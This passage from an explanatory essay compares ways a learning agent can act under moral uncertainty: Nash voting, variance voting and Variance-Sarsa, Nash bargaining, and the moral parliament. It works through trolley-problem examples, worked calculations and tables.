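In the example, a vote costs its absolute size, so a vote of −2 costs 2. The paper also considers charging the square, so that the same vote costs 4. With k actions available, the two costs for theory i at one step are

absolute cost = |Vᵢ(s, a₁)| + … + |Vᵢ(s, aₖ)|

quadratic cost = Vᵢ(s, a₁)² + … + Vᵢ(s, aₖ)²

The absolute cost resembles *cumulative voting*, in which a voter divides a fixed number of votes among the candidates as she likes. The quadratic cost resembles *quadratic voting*, in which each additional vote for the same option uses more of the voter's budget than the one before. Neither system normally allows votes against a candidate.

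A quadratic cost rewards a theory for spreading its votes over several steps or actions, while an absolute cost doesn't. In a constructed example, a theory has a budget of 1 and can cast a single vote of 1 under either cost. If it splits the budget evenly between two votes, each vote is 0.5 under the absolute cost, for a total of 1, and about 0.71 under the quadratic cost, for a total of about 1.41.

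Specialists in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for self-interested participants, generally prefer the quadratic cost. They usually argue that because each extra vote costs more in proportion to the number already bought, a voter who cares twice as much about a result has reason to buy about twice as many votes. With an absolute cost, each extra vote costs the same, so a voter who finds the first vote worth buying may as well keep buying. This argument assumes that every extra vote has roughly the same chance of changing the result, which is plausible in a large electorate. It is much less plausible with two theories voting with full information about each other's values, because an extra vote changes the result only if it takes one theory past the other.

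Ecoffet and Lehman used the absolute cost for their main results because it made training significantly more stable. The two costs gave the same results in the classic trolley problem, but different results in the problem where the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. With the quadratic cost, the agent sometimes lied and then didn't push, which is no better than walking away under utilitarianism and worse under deontology. This was rare with the absolute cost. Ecoffet and Lehman took lying without pushing as a sign that the networks had not trained properly. Their results therefore suggest that the absolute cost is easier to train with, but don't show which cost would be better if the theories voted perfectly.

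### Why credence multiplies the votes

Nash voting gives every theory the same budget and multiplies its votes by its credence. Setting budgets in proportion to credence and counting all votes equally would be simpler, and under an absolute cost it is equivalent, since a budget of 0.4 allows 0.4 votes. The two methods differ under a quadratic cost, because a budget of B then allows a single vote of size √B.

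Ecoffet and Lehman use the classic trolley problem to show a problem with making budgets depend on credence. Their agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. There is only one decision, so each theory spends its whole budget on its favourite option. For simplicity, they allow only positive votes. Utilitarianism casts √0.6 ≈ 0.77 votes for switching and deontology casts √0.4 ≈ 0.63 for doing nothing, so the agent switches.

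The designer then learns that deontology comes in two slightly different versions, both of which still favour doing nothing, and gives each 20%. Each version casts √0.2 ≈ 0.45, for a total of 0.89, so the agent now does nothing, even though the designer is no more confident in deontology than before. Sophie had a similar problem with My Favorite Theory, except that splitting utilitarianism in two reduced its influence, while splitting deontology here increases it.

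The effect grows with the number of versions. A theory with credence c that splits into n versions of equal credence casts n × √(c/n) = √(nc) votes in total. For example, a theory with 10% credence that splits into ten versions casts √1 = 1 vote, more than the √0.9 ≈ 0.95 cast by a single rival with 90%. Most ethical theories have many versions, so the result would depend heavily on how finely the designer divided them.

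Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this. Each theory votes with a full budget, and its vote is then weighted by 0.6 or 0.4. After the split, the two deontological versions have weights of 0.2 each, which still total 0.4. Ecoffet and Lehman claim this protection only for cases where the new versions share the old theory's preferences. If the versions disagree with each other, the result may change, as it should.

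### Training the voters

With the Borda count, a theory's votes follow directly from its ranking. In Nash voting, a theory's best vote depends on its remaining budget, possible later decisions and how its rivals will vote, so the designer has to search for a good strategy. Ecoffet and Lehman used *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several programs learn in the same environment, each from its own reward. This gives up the protection against misreported preferences, because each program learns whatever votes bring it the most reward, whether or not they reflect the strength of the theory's preferences.

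Each theory had a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network received the contents of the grid, the number X of people on the track, the credences and the theory's remaining budget. It produced four numbers, its votes on moving up, down, left and right. Since the votes were on moves, the networks also had to learn which moves mattered.

Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard method that makes a network more likely to repeat choices that turned out better than expected, while limiting how much each update changes it. Both networks learned from the same episodes, but each received rewards from its own theory. Training ran for 10 million steps, with 32 copies of the environment running at once and an update after every 128 steps in each copy. In each episode, X was a random number between 1 and 10, not necessarily whole.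 The networks varied their votes at random during training to explore, and Ecoffet and Lehman removed this variation when they tested the agent.

Every 500,000 steps they mapped what the agent did at each combination of credence and X, which gave 20 maps for each experiment. They normally reported the last map, but when the maps kept changing, they chose the one they judged most representative of the equilibrium. They presented only one set of maps for each variant. The maps can therefore show that a behaviour is possible under Nash voting, but not how reliably training leads to it. This matters little for the simplest experiment, because its result follows from the rule itself.

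### One trolley problem

In the classic trolley problem, switching harms one bystander and doing nothing harms X people, but only the harm of switching counts under deontology. If X is 1, the two options are equally bad under utilitarianism, so any credence in deontology above zero should be enough to stop the agent from switching. As X grows, more is at stake under utilitarianism, and Ecoffet and Lehman think a smaller credence in it should be enough to make the agent switch. They call this stakes sensitivity.

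Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won at every value of X, so the stakes had no effect on the result. The episode has only one decision, so neither theory gains anything by saving votes. Utilitarianism gains 1 from switching when X is 2 and 9 when X is 10, but in both cases the most it can do is use its whole budget, and deontology can do the same. Because the budgets are equal, the theory with the higher credence can always secure its preferred option, so it wins in every equilibrium.

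The same incentive explains why Nash voting does not choose the compromise in the double trolley problem. A theory that can win outright has no reason to vote for its second choice.

Nash voting showed the same insensitivity in a later experiment with more theories. *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) extended Ecoffet and Lehman's code with a third theory, based on justice, which considers whether the people at risk are crossing the road legally. In one new scenario, the agent can let the trolley hit X people or redirect it onto an animal. Under Nash voting, the agent learned to reduce harm to humans but didn't distinguish between small and large numbers of them. Pradhan and colleagues concluded that Nash voting is suitable only for settings with several sequential decisions.

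Pradhan and colleagues' result is what the argument about incentives predicts. When any number of theories face one choice between two options, each theory can spend its full budget on the option it prefers, and the side with more total credence wins. The experiment is weaker evidence about the voting rule because they also changed the reward. Their new formula adds up the theories' values weighted by credence, which is what voting was supposed to replace, so it is hard to tell how much of the agent's behaviour came from the votes. The two scenarios they report each contain a single dilemma, so they don't test their advice about sequences.

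### Two trolley problems on one budget

Ecoffet and Lehman tested a short sequence in which the agent faces the classic trolley problem twice in one episode. After the first trolley has hit someone, the grid resets and a second trolley sets off, but the theories don't get their votes back. The number of people on the track is drawn again at random for the second problem. The networks don't have this number while they vote on the first problem, but they do have the number of problems remaining.

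This time the agent's behaviour in the first problem depended partly on X. When few people were on the track, it tended to save votes for the second problem, where more people were likely to be in danger. The boundary between switching and doing nothing was irregular, which Ecoffet and Lehman attributed to unstable training.

A constructed example shows how saving votes can help a theory. Utilitarianism has 40% credence, deontology has 60%, and each has a budget of 1 to spend across two problems. In a single problem, utilitarianism would lose by 0.4 to 0.6. Deontology has the same amount at stake in both problems, because it always counts redirecting the trolley as a loss of 1. If it divides its budget evenly, it has 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 weighted votes in each. Utilitarianism can then win one of them by spending 0.8 there, which gives it 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

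Which problem utilitarianism should choose depends on X. Switching saves X − 1 people on balance, and the second problem has an average of 5.5 people on the track, so winning it is worth 4.5 on average. If the first problem has two people on the track, winning it is worth 1, and utilitarianism should save its votes for the second. If it has nine, winning it is worth 8, and utilitarianism should spend its votes immediately. A theory with minority credence then wins the first problem when many lives are at stake but not when few are.

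However, deontology's network also observes X, so it can predict that utilitarianism will spend heavily when X is high and move its own votes to the first problem to block it. Utilitarianism would then do better to save its votes. The incentive to save votes therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will become more willing to switch as X rises, and there may be no stable solution for the networks to learn.

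In the second problem, the sensitivity to X disappears. There is no later decision to save votes for, so the theory with more weighted votes remaining wins whatever X is. Ecoffet and Lehman write that the effect grows with the number of steps ahead, but they report only one repeated version of the classic problem, which has two rounds.

They point out that the repeated version is more realistic than the single one because real agents often face further decisions whose stakes they don't yet know. But real life isn't divided into episodes, so a designer would have to decide when the theories get new budgets. If they get them after every dilemma, Nash voting turns back into a weighted majority in choices like the classic trolley problem. If they get them once a year, a theory that has used all its votes by March has no say in an emergency in November. The rule uses no arbitrary unit of value,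 but how much the stakes matter depends on the period chosen, and proportional say gives no guidance on choosing it.

### Exhausting a rival's budget

Because theories share a budget period, one theory could also benefit when its rivals use up their votes. Ecoffet and Lehman raise the possibility that it could steer the agent into situations where those rivals have a great deal at stake, then outvote them afterwards. They call the possible results "anti-compromises", but they didn't investigate whether trained agents would produce them.

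This is easiest to see in another constructed case, with three theories that all have full budgets. Two have 40% credence each and the third has 20%, so the third can't outvote either of the others one-on-one. But it could lead the agent to a state where the other two very strongly favor opposite actions. If they spend their whole budgets on that decision, the third theory controls every later step.

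Even with only two theories, one can gain an advantage through a threat. Suppose deontology has 60% credence and utilitarianism 40%, each has a budget of 10 votes, and the agent could take an action that deontology regards as terrible and utilitarianism only slightly prefers. The theories vote at the same time, so deontology can't adjust its vote to utilitarianism's. To be sure of blocking the action, deontology must outvote the most utilitarianism could cast, which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 after weighting. That takes slightly more than 6.67 of its 10 votes. If utilitarianism spends nothing, it has 4 weighted votes against about 2 in the next decision and wins, although it would have lost that decision without the threat.

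These examples show that the rule permits such tactics, but not that a trained network would learn them, or that rival networks wouldn't learn to anticipate them and vote to keep the agent out of such situations. Ecoffet and Lehman compare the problem to failures seen when several learning agents compete, and suggest that methods for making those agents cooperate might help. Their experiments used only two theories. Pradhan and colleagues used three, but each scenario had only one dilemma, so a theory couldn't win a later decision by exhausting the others' budgets.

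## Tactical voting and the loss of compromise options

A theory that rates one option slightly above another would give the two nearly equal support if it voted sincerely. If it votes tactically, it may put its whole budget on the option it prefers to get a better result by its own values. Saving votes for a later decision is also tactical, but putting the whole budget on one option is simpler because it needs only one decision, and it is enough to stop Nash voting from choosing a compromise.

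### Why the middle option loses

Suppose that utilitarianism has 55% credence and deontology 45% in the double trolley problem with ten people on the main track. (The credences and ballots here are constructed.) The agent decides once. Each theory has a budget of 1, and each vote uses up an amount equal to its absolute size. A theory's sincere ballot is its values minus their average, scaled to use the whole budget.

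| | Push the man | Redirect onto two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, sincere votes | 0.29 | 0.21 | −0.50 |
| Deontology, sincere votes | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Weighted total | −0.06 | 0.18 | −0.11 |

Redirecting wins, but utilitarianism can get a better outcome by moving its whole voting budget to pushing. Pushing then wins with about 0.33, against 0.16 for doing nothing and 0.06 for redirecting, so one person is harmed instead of two.

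Deontology cannot then stop pushing from winning. Utilitarianism has put pushing 0.55 ahead of every other option, and deontology, with a budget of 1 and a weight of 0.45, can change the gap between two options by at most 0.45. If it spends its whole budget on either doing nothing or the compromise, that option loses to pushing by 0.45 to 0.55. If it votes only against pushing, pushing still has 0.10 and the other options have zero.

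The theory with more credence can always secure its favourite option by putting all its votes there, and the other theory can do no better than vote for its own favourite. Redirecting is neither theory's favourite, so it can't win in any equilibrium unless the credences are exactly equal.

The loss can be large. In an example that Ecoffet and Lehman use against random voting, one theory assigns three actions values of 0, 99 and 100, and another assigns them 100, 99 and 0. The middle action is almost perfect for both. Under Nash voting, a theory with 51% credence would give up the middle action to gain one point, and the other theory would lose 99.

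### The double trolley experiment

Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agent behaved as this argument predicts. Across 300 divisions of credence and 300 values of X, it always pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts.

Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the compromise was missing partly because of how much each network had learned about its rival. To test this, they invented "altered deontology", which assigns −1 to pushing, −4 to redirecting and 0 to doing nothing. It swaps deontology's values for pushing and redirecting, and was not meant as a serious ethical theory. In each training episode, each network played utilitarianism, deontology or altered deontology at random, without information about which one its rival was playing. In the test, utilitarianism always faced deontology. This time the agent occasionally redirected the trolley, and they concluded that tactical voting was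 partly responsible for the missing compromise.

The result is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A theory with most of the credence can win a single decision by putting its whole voting budget on its favourite option, whichever theory it faces, so hiding the rival's identity shouldn't matter there. It could matter on the grid, where the agent reaches an outcome through several moves and each network's best votes depend on which moves its rival will oppose. If so, the experiment shows how networks vote under that uncertainty, but a theory still has an incentive to put everything on its favourite in a single decision.

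Poor training could also have produced the compromise. If the three roles were equally likely, utilitarianism met deontology in only two out of nine training episodes, so the networks had less practice at the contest they were tested on. The agent's behaviour also kept changing during training, and one run isn't enough to separate the effect of not knowing the rival from the effect of learning badly. Separating them would take repeated runs and a comparison with networks that had equally little practice but knew their rivals.

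With a quadratic cost and known rivals, the agent sometimes compromised by redirecting the trolley when credence was almost evenly divided. Ecoffet and Lehman attributed this to unstable training, partly because the same cost also led the agent to lie pointlessly in the problem with the guard.

A constructed calculation suggests another explanation, that some of the instability may come from the voting rule itself. Under a quadratic cost, a theory with a budget of 1 can cast 0.71 votes for one option and −0.71 against another, changing the gap between them by 1.41. A theory that has to keep its favourite ahead of both other options can build a lead of only about 1.22 over each, so it needs about 53.6% credence to be sure of winning. If it has between 50% and 53.6%, each theory can counter any ballot the other casts. No fixed pair of ballots is then stable, and the compromise could win some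 of the time. This calculation covers one decision, not a series of moves on a grid, so it doesn't show that Ecoffet and Lehman were wrong.

### Can a theory vote tactically?

The tactical voting in Nash voting comes from the trained networks, not from the ethical theories themselves. A designer could avoid it by converting each theory's values into votes with a fixed formula, as Ecoffet and Lehman do in their other algorithm, which uses variance voting.

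The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that most voting systems sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences. Real elections can't easily avoid this, but Newberry and Ord (2021) note in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that anyone who only imagines an election among theories can stipulate that the voters report their preferences truthfully.

Even when theories must vote sincerely, the designer needs a rule for the size of their votes, because a theory's values can be stated sincerely in any unit. Sincere voting also doesn't guarantee a compromise. The Borda count uses each theory's true ranking, but it never makes redirecting the outright winner in the double trolley problem.

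Banning tactical voting also has a drawback, because it would stop theories from saving votes for more important decisions. Nash voting's limited sensitivity to stakes came from this saving. Giving way on a minor matter to get more on a major one is tactical, but it is also how people reach compromises. Two other proposals keep this kind of exchange and let the theories negotiate over the result.

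### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. The *disagreement point* is what each party would get if the talks failed. Writing dᵢ for its value under theory i, the agent chooses the option with the largest product

(W₁(a) − d₁)^C₁ × (W₂(a) − d₂)^C₂ × … × (Wₙ(a) − dₙ)^Cₙ

Each factor in the Nash product is an option's gain in choice-worthiness over the disagreement point under one theory, raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory. The agent considers only options that are at least as choice-worthy as the disagreement point under every theory. These options include lotteries, whose value under each theory is their expected choice-worthiness.

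Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by the same number, so the choice of unit doesn't change which option wins. Splitting a theory into two identical versions with half the credence each doesn't change the result either, because x^0.2 × x^0.2 = x^0.4.

In Nash bargaining, the agent applies a single formula directly to the theories' values. It involves no votes, budgets or training, unlike Nash voting, which is related to it only in name.

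The disagreement point is difficult to define because theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, a random draw in which each theory's favourite option is chosen with probability equal to the credence in that theory, and some fixed option such as doing nothing. The next table applies these to the double trolley problem in a constructed calculation, with ten people on the main track and even credences. Each cell gives utilitarianism's gain, then deontology's.

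| Disagreement point | Push the man | Redirect onto two | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result for each | 9, 0 | 8, 3 | 0, 4 | Redirect |
| Random draw | 4.5, −2 | 3.5, 1 | −4.5, 2 | Redirect |
| Doing nothing | 9, −4 | 8, −1 | 0, 0 | Do nothing |

With each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, redirecting has a product of √8 × √3 ≈ 4.9. Pushing and doing nothing each score zero, because each gives one theory no gain. No lottery does better than redirecting, which remains the best choice for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and about 89%. Outside that range, the agent should use a lottery. At 99% credence in utilitarianism, it should push with a probability of 91% and otherwise redirect. If lotteries are not allowed, it must redirect even at 99% credence, because pushing scores zero.

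If doing nothing is the disagreement point, deontology has a veto. Every other option is worse by deontology's values, so an agent with any nonzero credence in deontology lets the trolley hit ten people.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) derives the disagreement point from ownership. Each theory is assigned a share of the agent's resources in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and if there is no deal, that share is used as the theory recommends. If the agent has to choose between separate acts, the disagreement point is a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the agent's credence in it. In one of the paper's cases, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in two mine shafts that are about to flood. The agent is split evenly between Peter Singer's view, on which the animals' lives count equally, and Shelly Kagan's,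 on which a canary counts for less than a giraffe.

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

Without a deal, either the giraffes or the canaries are saved, with equal probability. This gamble is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft lets some of both survive and is worth more than the gamble on both views, so it is the agreed outcome, although it ranks first on neither.

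### Lotteries, bundles and tiny credences

Bargaining works poorly when there is no compromise option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if two theories disagree about two options, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst result, the bargaining solution is to choose each theory's favourite with probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. In the classic trolley problem, an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism would therefore switch the trolley with 60% probability, whether five people or five million were on the track.

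Lotteries also make Nash bargaining's tendency to favour compromise look less attractive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is dividing a sum of money between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. He has credence in two theories that differ on which cause does more good, but on both, each additional pound does as much good as the one before. Under Nash bargaining, James should divide the money in proportion to his credences, as many people feel they should. But he could equally well toss a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets the whole sum, since the expected value on each theory is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

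The result can also depend on whether the agent takes decisions together or separately. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has even credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which give these values:

| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
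| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over the four combinations together, she follows each theory on the question that matters more under that theory, so she lets two people die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. This outcome has a value of 9 under both theories. If she bargains over each decision separately, she tosses a fair coin for each one. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the expected value is 0 under both theories.

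Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious disadvantage compared with maximising expected choice-worthiness, which avoids the problem if the theories' scales are fixed in advance. Variance voting over the available options has the same problem. In this constructed example, Jenny's two decisions are both ties when she makes them separately, but the second combination wins easily if she considers all four combinations together.

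Considering a whole lifetime of choices together would avoid the problem, but no one can do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. Jenny can choose among all four combinations at once, so she should bargain over them together. This gives the right answer here, but two agents with the same credences and choices could reach different verdicts because one can plan more than the other.

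Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also ask whether bargaining prevents *fanaticism*, in which a theory with a tiny credence controls the decision because the stakes are enormous under that theory. In their example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but she devotes nearly all her time and money to them because about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. Nash bargaining offers some protection, because multiplying a theory's values by a trillion does not change the solution.

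The protection can fail if the disagreement point is much worse for the theory with the higher credence. In a constructed case, a theory with 99% credence judges option B to be 1,000 deaths worse than option A, and the disagreement point to be a million deaths worse than B. For a theory with 1% credence, the gain over the disagreement point is 2 from B and 1 from A. The agent chooses B because this doubles the second theory's gain and reduces the first theory's by only about 0.1%.

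In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choice-worthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person unsure about ethics should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. He developed the idea with Toby Ord, and Newberry and Ord were the first to treat it formally. The delegates can propose new options, trade votes on different questions and make deals. Then they vote, and the person acts on the result.

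Under an ordinary majority vote, delegates with 51% of the seats would have no need to negotiate. Newberry and Ord prefer *proportional chances voting*, in which each delegate votes for one option and the winner is drawn at random, so that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Without negotiation, this would amount to random dictatorship, in which a single theory drawn at random determines the choice.

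A constructed version of the double trolley problem shows how the threat of a random draw encourages compromise. There are ten people on the track, and utilitarianism has 60 delegates to deontology's 40. If everyone votes for their favourite, the agent pushes with a probability of 60% and otherwise does nothing. This is worth 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−10) = −4.6 to the utilitarians and 0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 0 = −2.4 to the deontologists. Redirecting is worth −2 to the utilitarians and −1 to the deontologists, so both groups gain if they all vote for it. The utilitarians could win a majority vote, but under the draw they accept a slightly worse result to remove a 40% chance of a much worse one. Both groups prefer redirecting to the draw for any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and about 89%. Nash bargaining gave the same range when the disagreement point was the worst result for each theory.

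A real draw could still select an option that almost every delegate opposes. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates negotiate and vote as if there will be a draw, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice, but because the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate that they don't know. In the classic trolley problem, which has no compromise option, this version selects the option favored by the theory with more delegates.

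In another example from Newberry and Ord, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs but not clams matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. My Favorite Theory recommends pork pie, and My Favorite Option recommends linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This judgement is informal, since the example does not specify how strong each theory's preferences are.

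Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can find compromises that maximising expected choice-worthiness would miss. In a constructed example, two theories value option A at 10 and 0, option B at 0 and 10, and option C at 4 and 4. Whatever weights the agent gives the theories, A or B has a weighted sum of at least 5, so C never wins. But with even credences, the parliament's draw between A and B is also worth 5 to each theory, so delegates who judge lotteries by their expected value would refuse C. The parliament they recommend could choose C only if its delegates disliked risk.

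Like bargaining, the parliament works better when it considers several decisions together, since delegates then have more to trade. Newberry and Ord accept that a single parliament for a whole lifetime of decisions would be impossible in practice, and they leave the size of each agenda to common sense.

They also think the parliament is less prone to fanaticism, because a theory doesn't get more delegates for assigning higher stakes to a decision. However, a small party can gain influence if its favourite option is terrible for everyone else. In another invented case, one delegate in a hundred supports an option that the others value at −10,000, while they value their own favourite at 0. Her vote lowers their expected value by 100, so they should accept any deal that changes her vote and lowers it by less than that. If the option with the most votes actually wins, hers had no chance of winning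 and the concession was unnecessary.

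## Variance voting in a learning agent, 2021 onwards

Bargaining and the moral parliament reach compromises through deals between theories, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman's other algorithm uses a fixed formula to turn each theory's Q-values into votes. They took the formula from variance voting, which philosophers had proposed for a single list of options. An agent that acts step by step faces a new list at every step, and nobody had specified whether to equalise the theories' variance at each step or over some longer period.

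### From a vote budget to a variance

Ecoffet and Lehman got their answer by restricting Nash voting. Each theory still has a budget for the whole episode, and each vote costs its square, but the votes now have to represent the theory's preferences. Since choice-worthiness has no fixed zero point or unit, a theory can still choose two things: a baseline βᵢ(s), which may differ from state to state, and a scale αᵢ, which stays the same throughout the episode. Its votes are then

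Vᵢ(s, a) = [Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s)] / αᵢ

The baseline can't affect which action wins, because it is subtracted equally from the theory's votes for all actions. It only affects the cost. A sum of squared distances from a number is smallest when that number is the mean, so the cost is lowest when the baseline is μᵢ(s), the theory's mean Q-value over the k available actions.

The scale does affect the result. Dividing by a smaller number makes the votes larger, so the best αᵢ for a theory is the smallest one it can afford. If the episode has n steps and the budget is nk, a theory that spends everything satisfies

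sum over all steps and actions of [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)]² / αᵢ² = nk

Solving for the scale gives

αᵢ² = average over the n steps of σᵢ²(s)

where σᵢ²(s) is the variance of the theory's Q-values across the actions in state s. The scale is therefore the square root of the average variance. A different budget would multiply every theory's votes by the same factor and leave the winner unchanged.

As a constructed example, suppose a theory votes on two decisions with two actions each. It rates the better action 2 points higher in the first decision and 10 points higher in the second. The variances are 1 and 25, their average is 13, and the scale is √13 ≈ 3.6. The theory therefore casts votes of about ±0.28 in the first decision and ±1.39 in the second. The squares of these four votes sum to 4, the theory's whole budget. Equalising the variance in each decision separately would give votes of ±1 in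 both.

The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplification. In a real episode, the votes determine which states the agent reaches and therefore which later votes take place. A theory that could take this into account might cast smaller votes now if they led to a better set of decisions later. The requirement of a single scale is equally important, because a theory that could pick a new scale in every state could save its budget on some decisions and cast larger votes on others. The restriction was meant to prevent this kind of tactical voting.

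Variance appears in the derivation because the cost is quadratic. Under the absolute cost that Ecoffet and Lehman used for their main Nash voting results, the same steps would make the median the baseline with the lowest cost and the average distance from the median the scale. That scale is one of the alternatives to variance that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also found defensible for single choices. So the derivation shows how to extend a measure of spread to a sequence of decisions, but it gives no independent reason to choose variance as the measure.

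### Variance-Sarsa

In the final rule, the average runs over the states that the agent visits under its own policy:

σᵢ² = average over visited states s of { [(Qᵢ(s, a₁) − μᵢ(s))² + … + (Qᵢ(s, aₖ) − μᵢ(s))²] / k }

chosen action = the a with the largest sum over theories of Cᵢ[Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / √(σᵢ² + ε)

The constant ε is one millionth, and it prevents a division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions in every state.

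The agent has to learn both the Q-values and the variances. In *Variance-Sarsa*, each theory has one small neural network for its Q-values and another for its average variance. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws new credences at random.
2. In state s, the agent computes the vote from the theories' current Q-values and takes the winning action a. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, in order to explore.
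3. The agent arrives in state s′, and each theory assigns a choice-worthiness to the step.
4. The agent holds the vote in s′ to find its next action, a′.
5. The program moves each theory's Q-value for taking a in s towards Wᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), the value of the step plus the value of what the agent will do next.
6. It moves each theory's estimated variance towards the variance of that theory's Q-values in s.

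Sarsa is named after the five items in each update: state, action, reward, state, action. The share of random actions falls from 10% at the start of training to zero by the end, so the final Q-values describe a policy without them.

The variance network receives the credences but not the state, so it can give only one number for each set of credences. The number with the smallest squared error is the average over the states visited. This lets the program compute the average in the formula without listing the states. Both kinds of network need the credences as input because a change in credence changes what the agent does, which changes the Q-values and the variances.

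### Why the stakes count

When an agent equalises the variance separately in each two-option choice, a theory's vote is the same whether five people or five million are on the track. Averaging the variance over states lets the vote vary with the number of people. The following hypothetical calculation treats the classic trolley problem as one decision, with X drawn uniformly from 1 to 10 in each episode.

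Under utilitarianism, switching is better by X − 1, so the variance in a given episode is (X − 1)²/4. Its average over all values of X is 6.75, which makes the scale about 2.60. Under deontology, doing nothing is always better by 1, so the variance is always 1/4 and the scale is 0.5. After rescaling, deontology favours doing nothing by 1/0.5 = 2 and utilitarianism favours switching by (X − 1)/2.60. With a credence of p in utilitarianism, the agent switches when

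p(X − 1)/2.60 > 2(1 − p)

| People on the track | Rescaled gap under utilitarianism | Rescaled gap under deontology | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 2 | 84% |
| 5 | 1.54 | 2 | 57% |
| 10 | 3.46 | 2 | 37% |

The numerator uses the gap in the current episode, and the denominator uses only the average over all episodes. Theories therefore have equal say across all situations taken together, but a theory counts for more in situations where more is at stake. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agent showed the same pattern, switching at lower credences in utilitarianism as X rose. Unlike Nash voting, it didn't need a second trolley problem in the episode to do this. Its behaviour stayed the same when they trained it with deontology's values multiplied by ten.

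One drawback of variance voting is that the agent's choice in a dilemma depends on how often it meets worse ones. By the same arithmetic, if X ranged from 1 to 100 in training, utilitarianism's scale would rise to about 28.6, and the credence needed to switch for ten people would rise from 37% to 86%. If X were five in every episode, the agent would follow a simple weighted majority again. The designer has to choose a period for the budget in Nash voting and a range of situations for the average in variance voting, and the principle of proportional say gives no guidance on either choice.

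A different problem arises when an agent meets an extreme case outside that range. If it learned its scales with one to ten people on the track and then faces a dilemma with five million, the scales stay the same, so a credence of about one in a million in utilitarianism is enough to make it switch. Some people will welcome that result when five million lives are at stake. But any theory that assigns enormous stakes to an unusual situation would have the same influence, and rescaling was attractive partly because it protected against such theories.

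Averaging also favours theories that rarely have anything at stake. Suppose two theories vote on a long series of unrelated two-option decisions. One values the options 1 apart in every decision. The other does so in one decision out of a hundred and values them equally in the rest. The second theory's average variance is a hundredth of the first's, so its scale is a tenth and its votes are ten times as large when it values the options differently. It wins those decisions even with a credence of 10%. Under Nash voting, a theory could get a similar advantage by learning to save its votes, but under variance voting the advantage follows from the formula.

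### Lying to the guard for nothing

Sincere votes are only as reliable as the Q-values they are based on. In the problem with the guard, each theory's Q-value for lying has to include a prediction of the later vote on pushing.

Q-learning and Sarsa make the forecast differently. After a step from s to s′, they move theory i's Q-value towards

Q-learning: Wᵢ + γ × (the highest Qᵢ(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

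Sarsa: Wᵢ + γ × Qᵢ(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent takes

Q-learning suits an agent with one reward function, because that agent will take the action with the highest value. With several theories, it produces the illusion of control, because it estimates each theory's values as if that theory alone will determine the agent's later actions.

The earlier example with five people on the track shows how often this matters. With the theories' values unchanged and their scales fixed and equal, only the credences weight the votes. Once the agent has lied, pushing is 4 points better than holding back under utilitarianism and 4 points worse under deontology, so the agent pushes only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. Q-learning nevertheless gives lying a utilitarian value of −1, as if the push were certain, against −5 for walking away. Under deontology, the lie itself is only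 half a point worse than walking away. If p is the credence in utilitarianism, lying wins the first vote when 4p > 0.5(1 − p), or when p is above 11%. Between 11% and 50%, then, the agent lies but doesn't push.

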